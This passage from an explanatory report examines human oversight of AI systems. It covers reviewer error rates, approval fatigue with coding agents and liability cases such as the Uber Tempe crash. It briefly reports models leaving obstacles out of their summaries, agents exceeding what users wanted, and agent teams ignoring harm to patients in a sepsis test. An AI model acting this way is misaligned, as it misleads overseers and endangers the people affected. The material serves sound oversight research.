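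The manager has to work through every claim under this procedure, so the company loses much of the time it hoped to save. A company could use the procedure only for its most serious decisions and a random sample of the others. The sample would also give the manager regular practice at deciding without help, which may slow the loss of skill.

#### Planted errors

Airport security staff regularly see images of weapons that X-ray software has inserted into pictures of ordinary luggage. An insurer could add wrong letters to the manager's queue in the same way, as long as the software removes them before they reach a customer. The manager would then see errors more often and learn at once about any planted ones they missed. Wolfe's group found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding rare targets afterwards.

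The planted errors must resemble the system's real mistakes. A manager who learns to spot letters with the wrong customer's name may still miss a refusal based on a misreading of the policy.

#### Fewer cases to review

Having people review fewer outputs can leave fewer errors than having them review everything. Suppose the insurer's software picks out the 1,000 letters most likely to be wrong, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. At the same hit and false alarm rates as before, the manager catches 36 errors and introduces errors into 19 correct letters. That leaves 83 errors, compared with 238 if the manager reviews every letter. The manager also has ten times as long for each letter, which may improve both rates.

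Nobody looks at the 40 errors in the letters the software did not select. If the software is bad at recognising a certain kind of mistake, the manager may never see any mistakes of that kind, so the company still needs to check a random sample of the unselected letters.

### How to read an override rate

Companies and regulators often look at the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, because software records it automatically. In the detection model, this rate is p·h + (1 − p)·f, where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, h is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer rejects. Because the rate combines both kinds of rejection, very different reviewers can have the same rate.

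If 1 per cent of the 10,000 letters are wrong, a perfect manager rejects those 100 and has an override rate of 1 per cent. A manager who rejects 100 letters at random has the same rate, but on average catches only one error and wrongly rejects 99 correct letters. A manager who accepts everything without reading it has an override rate of zero, but so does a diligent manager whose system made no mistakes that month.

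A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers catch a system's errors either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the system's advice very often and still failed to prevent its discrimination. In the original example, the manager rejects 258 letters, but only 60 of those rejections are correct.

A reviewer's acceptance rate may also reflect habit. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they, or others on the same project, had accepted many before. They may have been approving out of habit, or the tool may work better for some people and projects. A sudden change in one reviewer's rate is more informative than the rate itself, because it gives a supervisor reason to check whether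 the system, the cases or the reviewer has changed.

To find out whether review works, someone has to independently check a sample of the decisions, including those the reviewer accepted. This is slow when errors are rare. After the manager's review, about 40 of the 9,742 accepted letters are still wrong, so an auditor who rechecked 500 of them would expect to find two. Auditors can get an answer sooner by planting errors. If the manager catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true hit rate for errors of that kind is probably between 45 and 74 per cent. To measure the false alarm rate, auditors have to separately check the letters the manager rejected.

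Few rules require such tests. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people were unable to perform the oversight most of the policies called for. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why regulators may hesitate to require tests. A checklist is simple but may not reveal whether oversight is effective, while experiments in every workplace would be expensive. For an insurer that already logs each approval, though, planting 50 wrong letters would take a few hours of work, plus the manager's time to review them.

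## Supervising AI agents: permission requests, plans and interruption

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge a stream of small steps, such as opening a file or running a command, rather than one finished text, as a manager does when reviewing an AI-drafted letter. A step that looks harmless may matter only because of what the agent does twenty steps later. Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the company's public programming interface. Anthropic also reports that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

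### Where a person can step in

Suppose a developer at the insurance company asks an agent to find and fix the fault that makes the claims system pay some customers twice. The developer can act at six points.

| Point in the run | What the developer sees | What the developer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and permissions | The files, commands and accounts the agent may use | The situations the agent will meet |
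| Plan | The steps the agent proposes | Whether the agent will keep to them |
| Permission request | One command, perhaps with a short explanation | How the command fits with later steps |
| Watching | A fast-moving log of actions and stated reasons | Whether those reasons really produced the actions |
| Interrupting | The work so far | Whether an earlier step has already done damage elsewhere |
| Review of the result | The changed code, the test results and the agent's summary | Whatever the tests do not cover and the summary leaves out |

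The developer has the most power at the start, when a limit on the agent can rule out a whole class of damage. But the developer also knows the least then, and has to guess what the agent will run into. By the end, the developer can find out much more about what happened, but may only be able to repair the damage.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. They found four forms of oversight: control before the task, planning together with the agent, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards.

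The developers differed most in how they set limits on the agent. One kept a list of things it must never delete, while another had barely changed the default settings. Most relied on the wording of their prompts and felt they had little control over how the agent worked. They put more effort into planning, splitting tasks into pieces they could test separately. One sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the problem.

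Hardly anyone watched the agent at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because small tasks finished quickly. One developer found that interrupting the agent to correct it did not get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the result. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Each correction created more work because the agent might change other parts of the code, so the developer had to read everything again.

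### Plans, tests and summaries as substitutes for the work

To save time, the developers took four shortcuts. They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed instead of reading closely, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

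Relying on tests is the most defensible of these shortcuts, because a test runs the code rather than relying on the agent's report. But a test checks only what someone thought to check. In the insurance example, a test might confirm that no customer in the sample data receives the same payment twice. The agent's fix could pass that test and still block the second instalment of a claim that the company had agreed to pay in two parts. If the agent also wrote the test, the fix and the test may contain the same misunderstanding.

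One of the interviewed developers would accept code without reading it if people took full responsibility for the tests. People would then exercise control by specifying what the software must do. That could work where the tests are complete, but tests are also hard to check. They are made up of assertions, and programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment recognised only about half of the wrong ones.

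The agent's own summary can mislead by omission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the two new models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the problem, headed "Blocker Deception". A developer who reads that the agent has fixed the double payments will not ask about last year's claims unless something shows that the agent could not open them. The software around the agent could show this by automatically listing every failed step, whatever the summary contains.

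The interviews show what such shortcuts look like, but not how common they are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers had generous computing budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. The researchers asked them what they did before, during and after a run, so the four forms of oversight partly reflect the questions.

### Three hundred requests an hour

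Requiring permission for every action soon takes more time than anyone has, although it seems to give a person the most control. Suppose an agent performs 300 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. An hour of the agent's work then needs 150 minutes of review. The company can employ two and a half reviewers per agent or let the agent wait, which extends the hour's work to three and a half hours. A single reviewer who keeps pace has 12 seconds per action, or 4 seconds with three agents running at once. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes the same problem at Anthropic's customers, where the person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

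Users approve most permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users accepted 93 per cent of requests at the time of that post. By August 2026 they accepted 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Like any override rate, that figure does not show how carefully people review, since most commands are harmless. But users of the same product reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes. They may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, but the rate suggests that people engage more with a single question in ordinary language about what they want than with repeated requests to run commands.

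Many users also switch the requests off. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written standing permissions that let almost any command run without a request. Requiring constant approval can therefore leave a person with less control than requiring it rarely.

#### A test with one dangerous command

To measure approval fatigue, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers rejected it in 143 sessions (13.6 per cent). The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

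An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 that the check let through, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product and made auto mode the default that month. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so developers at work may do better. Those who reached the fiftieth request may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Even so, 13.6 per cent is low enough that a company that relies on such approvals ought to run a similar test on its own staff before assuming they do better.

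An earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

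Users know what they meant better than any software does, so it would be sensible to rely mainly on the automated check to recognise dangerous commands and to ask the user about intentions. Auto mode does a little of this by going back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

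### Approving less and interrupting more

Before changing the default, Anthropic studied how people's habits develop with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

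Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop without giving up oversight.

The same numbers also support a less favourable reading. Experienced users removed the approval step in twice as many sessions as beginners, but still left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that they do not intervene much more often than beginners. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in only 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17 per cent. If those shares also hold for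 experienced users, they step in with context or a correction in only about 3 per cent of turns.

These data cannot confirm either reading, because they do not show how many harmful actions people stopped. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike the agent's mistakes may also quit long before their 750th session, leaving mostly users who trust it. Researchers could measure how often these users notice a fault by planting one in sessions that run without approvals.

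People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex, so people are less involved where the work is harder to check. Both figures are upper limits, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help the supervisor as long as the agent recognises when it is uncertain, which the study did not test.

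Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether someone is in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require people to approve every action. The company gains when customers let its agents run for longer, but its experiment with the dangerous command supports the advice against requiring approval for every action. The ability to intervene is harder to enforce than approval, because an inspector can check a log for approvals but would have to run a drill to find out whether someone could have intervened in time.

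### When several agents share the work

Companies also combine agents into teams, in which one agent divides a task and others carry out the parts. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent running on the same model. In one experiment, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

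The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To reach 95 per cent, the software had to treat at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The budget covered treatment for only 14, half of those with sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

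Teams of nine agents gave up more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a company cannot use tests of a single agent to predict how a team will behave.

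Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Each agent kept to its assigned part, which is usually what people want it to do.

The most dependable remedy was to have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent safety lead, with the authority to change any file. Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably helped.

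The experiment had no human supervisors, but a person who approves eight modules one by one could easily miss the same problem. Someone has to test the assembled system and have the power to change it. A hospital should also make the choice between lives and cost itself. If the agents had to report any goals they could not meet together, the hospital would have one important question to answer, and it could do so without reading any code.

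### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In the short term, repeated requests wear down people's attention. Over months, people lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour such output, and the next reviewer will find faults harder to spot.

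Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, since the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests accumulated. The evidence for lost skill comes largely from other kinds of work, such as the Polish colonoscopies. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it in agents.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but point out that a tired reviewer has little attention left for an explanation, and that no screen design can offset the fatigue of a working day spent approving requests.

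Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the agent and the reviewer's job. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit. Before an important approval, the interface could prompt the reviewer to identify the assumption the decision rests on. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and withhold approval power from anyone who profits from quick approvals. They could also track whether review times are falling while the work grows more complex, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate performance.

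### Limits, reversible actions and escalation

Another response is to ask people for fewer decisions during the run. Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which people do most of their oversight beforehand. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. She gains little from the agent if she has to approve each reply, but if she only looks at patterns every few weeks, she may find out too late that many harmless-looking replies have together done serious harm.

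She therefore sets rules, priorities and conditions for escalation before the agent starts. The agent may decline routine invitations, for example, but must pass on anything from a journalist. Afterwards she reviews its actions and revises the rules. Managers delegate to employees in much the same way, but employees pick up many expectations without being told. The research leader has to write these down for an agent, even those that are obvious to her colleagues, such as keeping unpublished results confidential.

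A written rule can fail because it is badly chosen, the system translates it wrongly into practice, the agent doesn't follow it, or the later inspection misses the problem. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, address the agent's failure to follow a rule by enforcing limits outside the agent. A specification lists the tools and data each agent may use and the points at which it must wait for a person, and separate software blocks everything else. Their prototype demonstrates the main mechanisms. By contrast, most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had only put their wishes in a prompt, which an agent may not follow.

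Reversible actions need less advance approval because someone can undo them. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, make up only 0.8 per cent of what agents do through its interface. In the illustrative case of 300 actions an hour, that would be two or three. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and still have half the hour to check a sample of the rest. The estimate comes from Claude's own classification of single actions, about half of them in programming, where developers can usually restore an earlier version. Other work would produce more irreversible steps, though a company can sometimes make them reversible, as the insurer could by holding every refusal letter for a day before sending it.

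Undoing an action also depends on someone noticing in time that it was wrong. Zhu and Cai would therefore give an agent more power only where there is evidence that its permissions are limited, its failures are detected and recovery is safe. By that standard, a narrow coding agent may deserve more freedom than a more capable agent that operates someone's account by clicking on the screen, because developers can test and compare every change the coding agent makes.

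Anticipatory oversight does not fully answer Mitchell and colleagues. A person who handles two or three serious requests an hour has time to think, but gets less practice and knows less about what the agent has been doing. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what an agent may do without approval, so the two positions differ mainly in emphasis. Limits reduce decisions to a manageable number, and the person stays able to make them through practice.

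### Would such limits satisfy Article 14?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. This excludes most coding agents but would include an agent that screens job applicants. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, which gives some support to Baum and colleagues' view that limits set in advance can count as oversight.

Limits alone would not be enough, however, because the recruiter must also be able to monitor the agent and step in. An employer who writes the rules in January and first looks at the agent's decisions in June is not overseeing the agent. The claim to meaningful oversight is much stronger if the agent refers doubtful applications to the recruiter, the recruiter inspects a sample every week, and rejections go out only after a delay. Without the delay, the recruiter might discover a wrongful rejection only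 after someone else has the job. For remote biometric identification, limits cannot replace the two people who normally have to confirm each match.

The GDPR is a bigger obstacle. If the agent rejects an applicant under rules that a recruiter wrote months earlier, and nobody considers the application, the decision is still solely automated. The employer would need either one of the exceptions in Article 22 or a person who considers the case before the rejection. That person does not have to approve every step. The agent could take hundreds of small actions an hour within its limits, such as collecting documents, checking dates and comparing qualifications, while the recruiter decides on the applicants it proposes to reject. At five minutes each, one recruiter could consider twelve applicants an hour.

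## Who answers for the result when a person has signed off

Suppose the insurer's manager approves a letter that wrongly refuses a claim, and the customer complains. The recorded click shows who released the letter, so everyone will look first at the manager. The customer can usually still take the company to court. But the company can discipline the manager and tell the customer that a qualified person reviewed the case and made a mistake.

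Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the losses. On their account, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had a role with duties attached, helped to cause the outcome, and had the capacity to act responsibly, which includes access to the relevant information. A sign-off rule gives the manager the role and a part in causing the result without providing access to the information in the claim file.

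### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

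Rules can produce the same effect, as in the case of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries, and that the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. A required signature weakens both of these protections against blame, because it identifies a person from the first day and suggests that they had checked the output.

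Elish writes about how the public assigns blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability, though she expects public perceptions to influence courts and official inquiries.

### Agency laundering

Rubel and his co-authors describe a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee that she knows will vote her way. When colleagues complain, she replies that it was the committee's decision. According to Rubel and colleagues, a person or organisation launders its agency if it

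1. is morally responsible for some area of activity
2. gives a process, person or other entity a causal part in it
3. presents that process or person as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable
4. thereby obscures how far it caused the result itself
5. and so fails to account properly for what happened.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair who believes in departmental democracy may appoint a committee and correctly predict its vote. She owes her colleagues an explanation of why she delegated the decision, and she can give one.

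In most of their cases, software obscures the role of the people behind it. The Houston school district dismissed teachers based on scores from a commercial formula. It would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score because it would have had to pay to reanalyze the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score. With nominal sign-off, a person usually obscures the role of the software and the people who set it up. The definition covers this too, since a person can meet the second condition. This use of someone's formal approval to move blame away from those who designed, deployed or profited from a system is accountability laundering.

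The term "moral crumple zone" describes who gets blamed, whether or not anyone intended it. A responsible party launders its responsibility to avoid explaining itself, and it can do this without a scapegoat. If the insurer openly admits that it gave the manager four hundred letters and no files, but the newspapers still blame the manager, the manager is in a crumple zone and the insurer has not laundered its responsibility. If the insurer tells customers that trained staff examine every claim, and the customers give up, it has laundered its responsibility even though nobody has been blamed.

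### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as safety driver, to take over if the software failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

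Vasquez had some real control, since a driver watching the road would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a video. Her lawyers disputed this, saying she was reading work messages on a second phone.

Uber had made several decisions that left the driver as almost the only safeguard. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not equipped it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent, then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do, partly to let the driver take over. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. About five months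 before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely watched recordings from the camera that faced the driver, which could have revealed her phone use.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. These are safety findings, because the agency does not assign legal blame. The decisions about criminal charges drew a sharper distinction between Vasquez and Uber. In March 2019, a county prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving reasons (Polk, 2019). Polk's office had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company.

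Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber put her in the car alone, a crash was only a matter of time. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

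Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could see the road, brake and put down her phone, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not see the water level in their reactor. But the NTSB also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. When Uber resumed testing, it made changes that Vasquez could not have made herself: it put a second person in the car, installed a camera that alerts drivers who look away, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and left the emergency braking on.

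There is less evidence of laundering. Uber gave investigators a detailed account of its failings, and it was the police chief who said within days that the company was probably not at fault.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury, unlike a criminal court, can divide fault by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

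On 1 August 2025 the jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee and one-third on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) puts the total against Tesla at $243 million. About $43 million was the company's share of the compensation, and $200 million was punitive damages.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed, Electrek reports. In July, two business-friendly groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation challenges the punitive award, arguing that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive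 Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026).

Punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, so the driver's larger share of the fault does not settle that question. If the appeal court struck out only the punitive award, Tesla would still owe about $43 million, and the division of fault would stand.

That division of responsibility matters when a person signs off on a machine's action. Elish recalls that in 2015 Tesla proposed having drivers approve each automatic lane change with the turn signal, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers could not abdicate responsibility. The jury accepted that the driver was responsible but still held the maker liable for its own part.

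### Signatures that certify work

Some professions attach a specific duty to a signature. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its legal arguments have a basis in law, but does not guarantee that those arguments will succeed.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without checking the cases. The judge wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using AI, but fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because they had stood by the fake cases after the other side questioned them.

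In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case because of invented citations. One had obtained the citations from ChatGPT, and the other two had failed to check them. The judge did not sanction their firm, which she found had acted reasonably to prevent such misuse.

These penalties seem fair because a lawyer can find out in minutes whether a judgment exists, and can decline to file until someone has checked. But they have not stopped the practice. Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 decisions on AI-invented material by the end of 2025. Many involved people without lawyers, and nobody knows how many more filings would have contained fake cases if signing had carried no duty.

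#### Engineers

American engineers face a stricter rule than lawyers, who may sign a stranger's draft after checking it. Engineers may generally seal drawings only if they prepared them or had "responsible charge" of the work, which means direct control and personal supervision. They normally cannot seal a stranger's finished design just because it looks right. The rule resembles the one in copyright law that adopting a finished picture does not make someone its author, though its purpose is safety. Many important choices in a design, such as the loads it assumes, are hard to work out from the drawing.

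In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the roof, which doubled the load on a critical connection. The engineering firm stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but nobody there had calculated whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the two responsible engineers, and an appeal court held that an engineer who seals plans cannot pass the responsibility to someone else.

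It is unsettled how much an engineer must direct an AI system's work to have responsible charge of the resulting design. An engineer who sets the loads, chooses the structural system and independently recalculates the critical connections has a good case, but the case is poor for one who only checks the dimensions on a finished drawing.

#### Mathematicians on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, states in its *Call for Papers* that everyone listed as an author on a 2027 submission must be human and is responsible for the work. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantial use. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them, and the organisers fear that some authors will give talks but be unable to answer basic questions.

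STOC authors must submit a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. The conference's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but require a visible human author to give the talk. Reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper because of a poor talk.

The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions. Watching a 25-minute video for each would take 500 to 667 hours, or about five to seven hours for each of its 99 members. That is much quicker than checking every proof, but an author can clearly explain a proof that contains an error, or rehearse a recorded talk without being able to answer questions about it. Only one author has to appear, so the video provides little evidence of whether the others understand the paper. STOC describes the policies as experiments.

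#### Senior approval at Amazon

In early 2026, after several outages, newspapers reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon disputed parts of the coverage, and it is unclear how widely any such rule applied.

Requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes could help if the engineer knows the system and has time to look. But if ten developers each submit six changes a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take 15 hours a day, and the engineer would be as prone to approval fatigue as someone supervising an AI agent. When the next outage comes, the engineer will be on record as having approved the change, even if they had no time to review it properly.

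Amazon's later guidance focuses on the developers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, says that the outcome matters most, not the tools. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that the company's revised description of the job puts results for customers above how much AI an engineer uses. Under that approach, developers could hardly blame the tool for a fault. They also usually know more about a change than a senior colleague who first sees it at the approval stage.

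### Does having to answer make people careful?

The argument for sign-off is that someone has to answer for the result. A customer who is wrongly refused can demand reasons from a manager but not from a language model. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. A person who expects to explain a decision later also has a motive to find reasons for it before signing.

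A rough calculation shows when that motive works. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of the insurer's letters are wrong and the manager catches 60 per cent of those, so each check stops 0.006 wrong letters on average. If a check takes ten minutes of the manager's time, worth $5, and the manager cares only about money, checking is worthwhile when a wrong letter that gets through costs the manager more than $833 (5 divided by 0.006).

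If the manager cannot see the claim file, the check may stop no wrong letters, and no penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile. The same is true if the manager is not allowed to hold a letter back. If the company docks the manager $200 for every letter held back, and the manager wrongly holds back 2 per cent of the correct letters, the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile roughly doubles, to about $1,700. Most managers also care about their customers and their reputation, but even a conscientious manager cannot find the error without the file. Similarly, an officer approving the strike on Minab could not have found the error in a database entry that was ten years out of date.

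Sign-off therefore gives the signer a reason to be careful only if they can tell what is wrong and can refuse. They must also be able to refuse on good grounds without being punished, or they have to weigh the customer's interests against their own. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents often fail the first condition, because companies tell users to double-check the output but give them almost no means to do it. Harsher penalties can make matters worse, because a frightened manager may refuse every doubtful letter, including the correct ones, and careful people may decline the job.

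### Making the organisation answer

The organisation that deploys a system decides how many cases a reviewer gets, what the reviewer sees and whether refusing to sign off counts against them. It can also see errors across thousands of cases. Those are good reasons to make it liable whether or not an employee has signed.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and the customer did not have to identify an employee at fault.

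A human signature can make it harder to hold an organization liable for a harmful AI output. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence. Suppose a nurse approves an AI system's recommended dose without access to the patient's full record, and the dose is harmful. If no reasonable nurse could have spotted the error, the hospital may argue that it isn't liable because the nurse wasn't negligent. The patient would then have to show that the hospital was itself negligent in setting up the review that way, or sue the system's maker.

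Suing the maker is becoming easier in Europe. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not negligence. It covers injury and property damage but does not cover the loss from a wrongly refused loan.

Holding the organisation liable also has a weakness, because a large company may treat damages as a cost of doing business, and the executive who cut the review time may never personally pay any of them. Rule 11 addresses this by normally making a law firm jointly responsible when one of its lawyers breaks the rule, so both have a reason to check. The Tesla jury also divided responsibility between two parties according to how much it thought each was at fault. Both approaches suit shared control better than the outcome in Tempe, where only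 the driver faced criminal charges.

### Telling real accountability from laundered accountability

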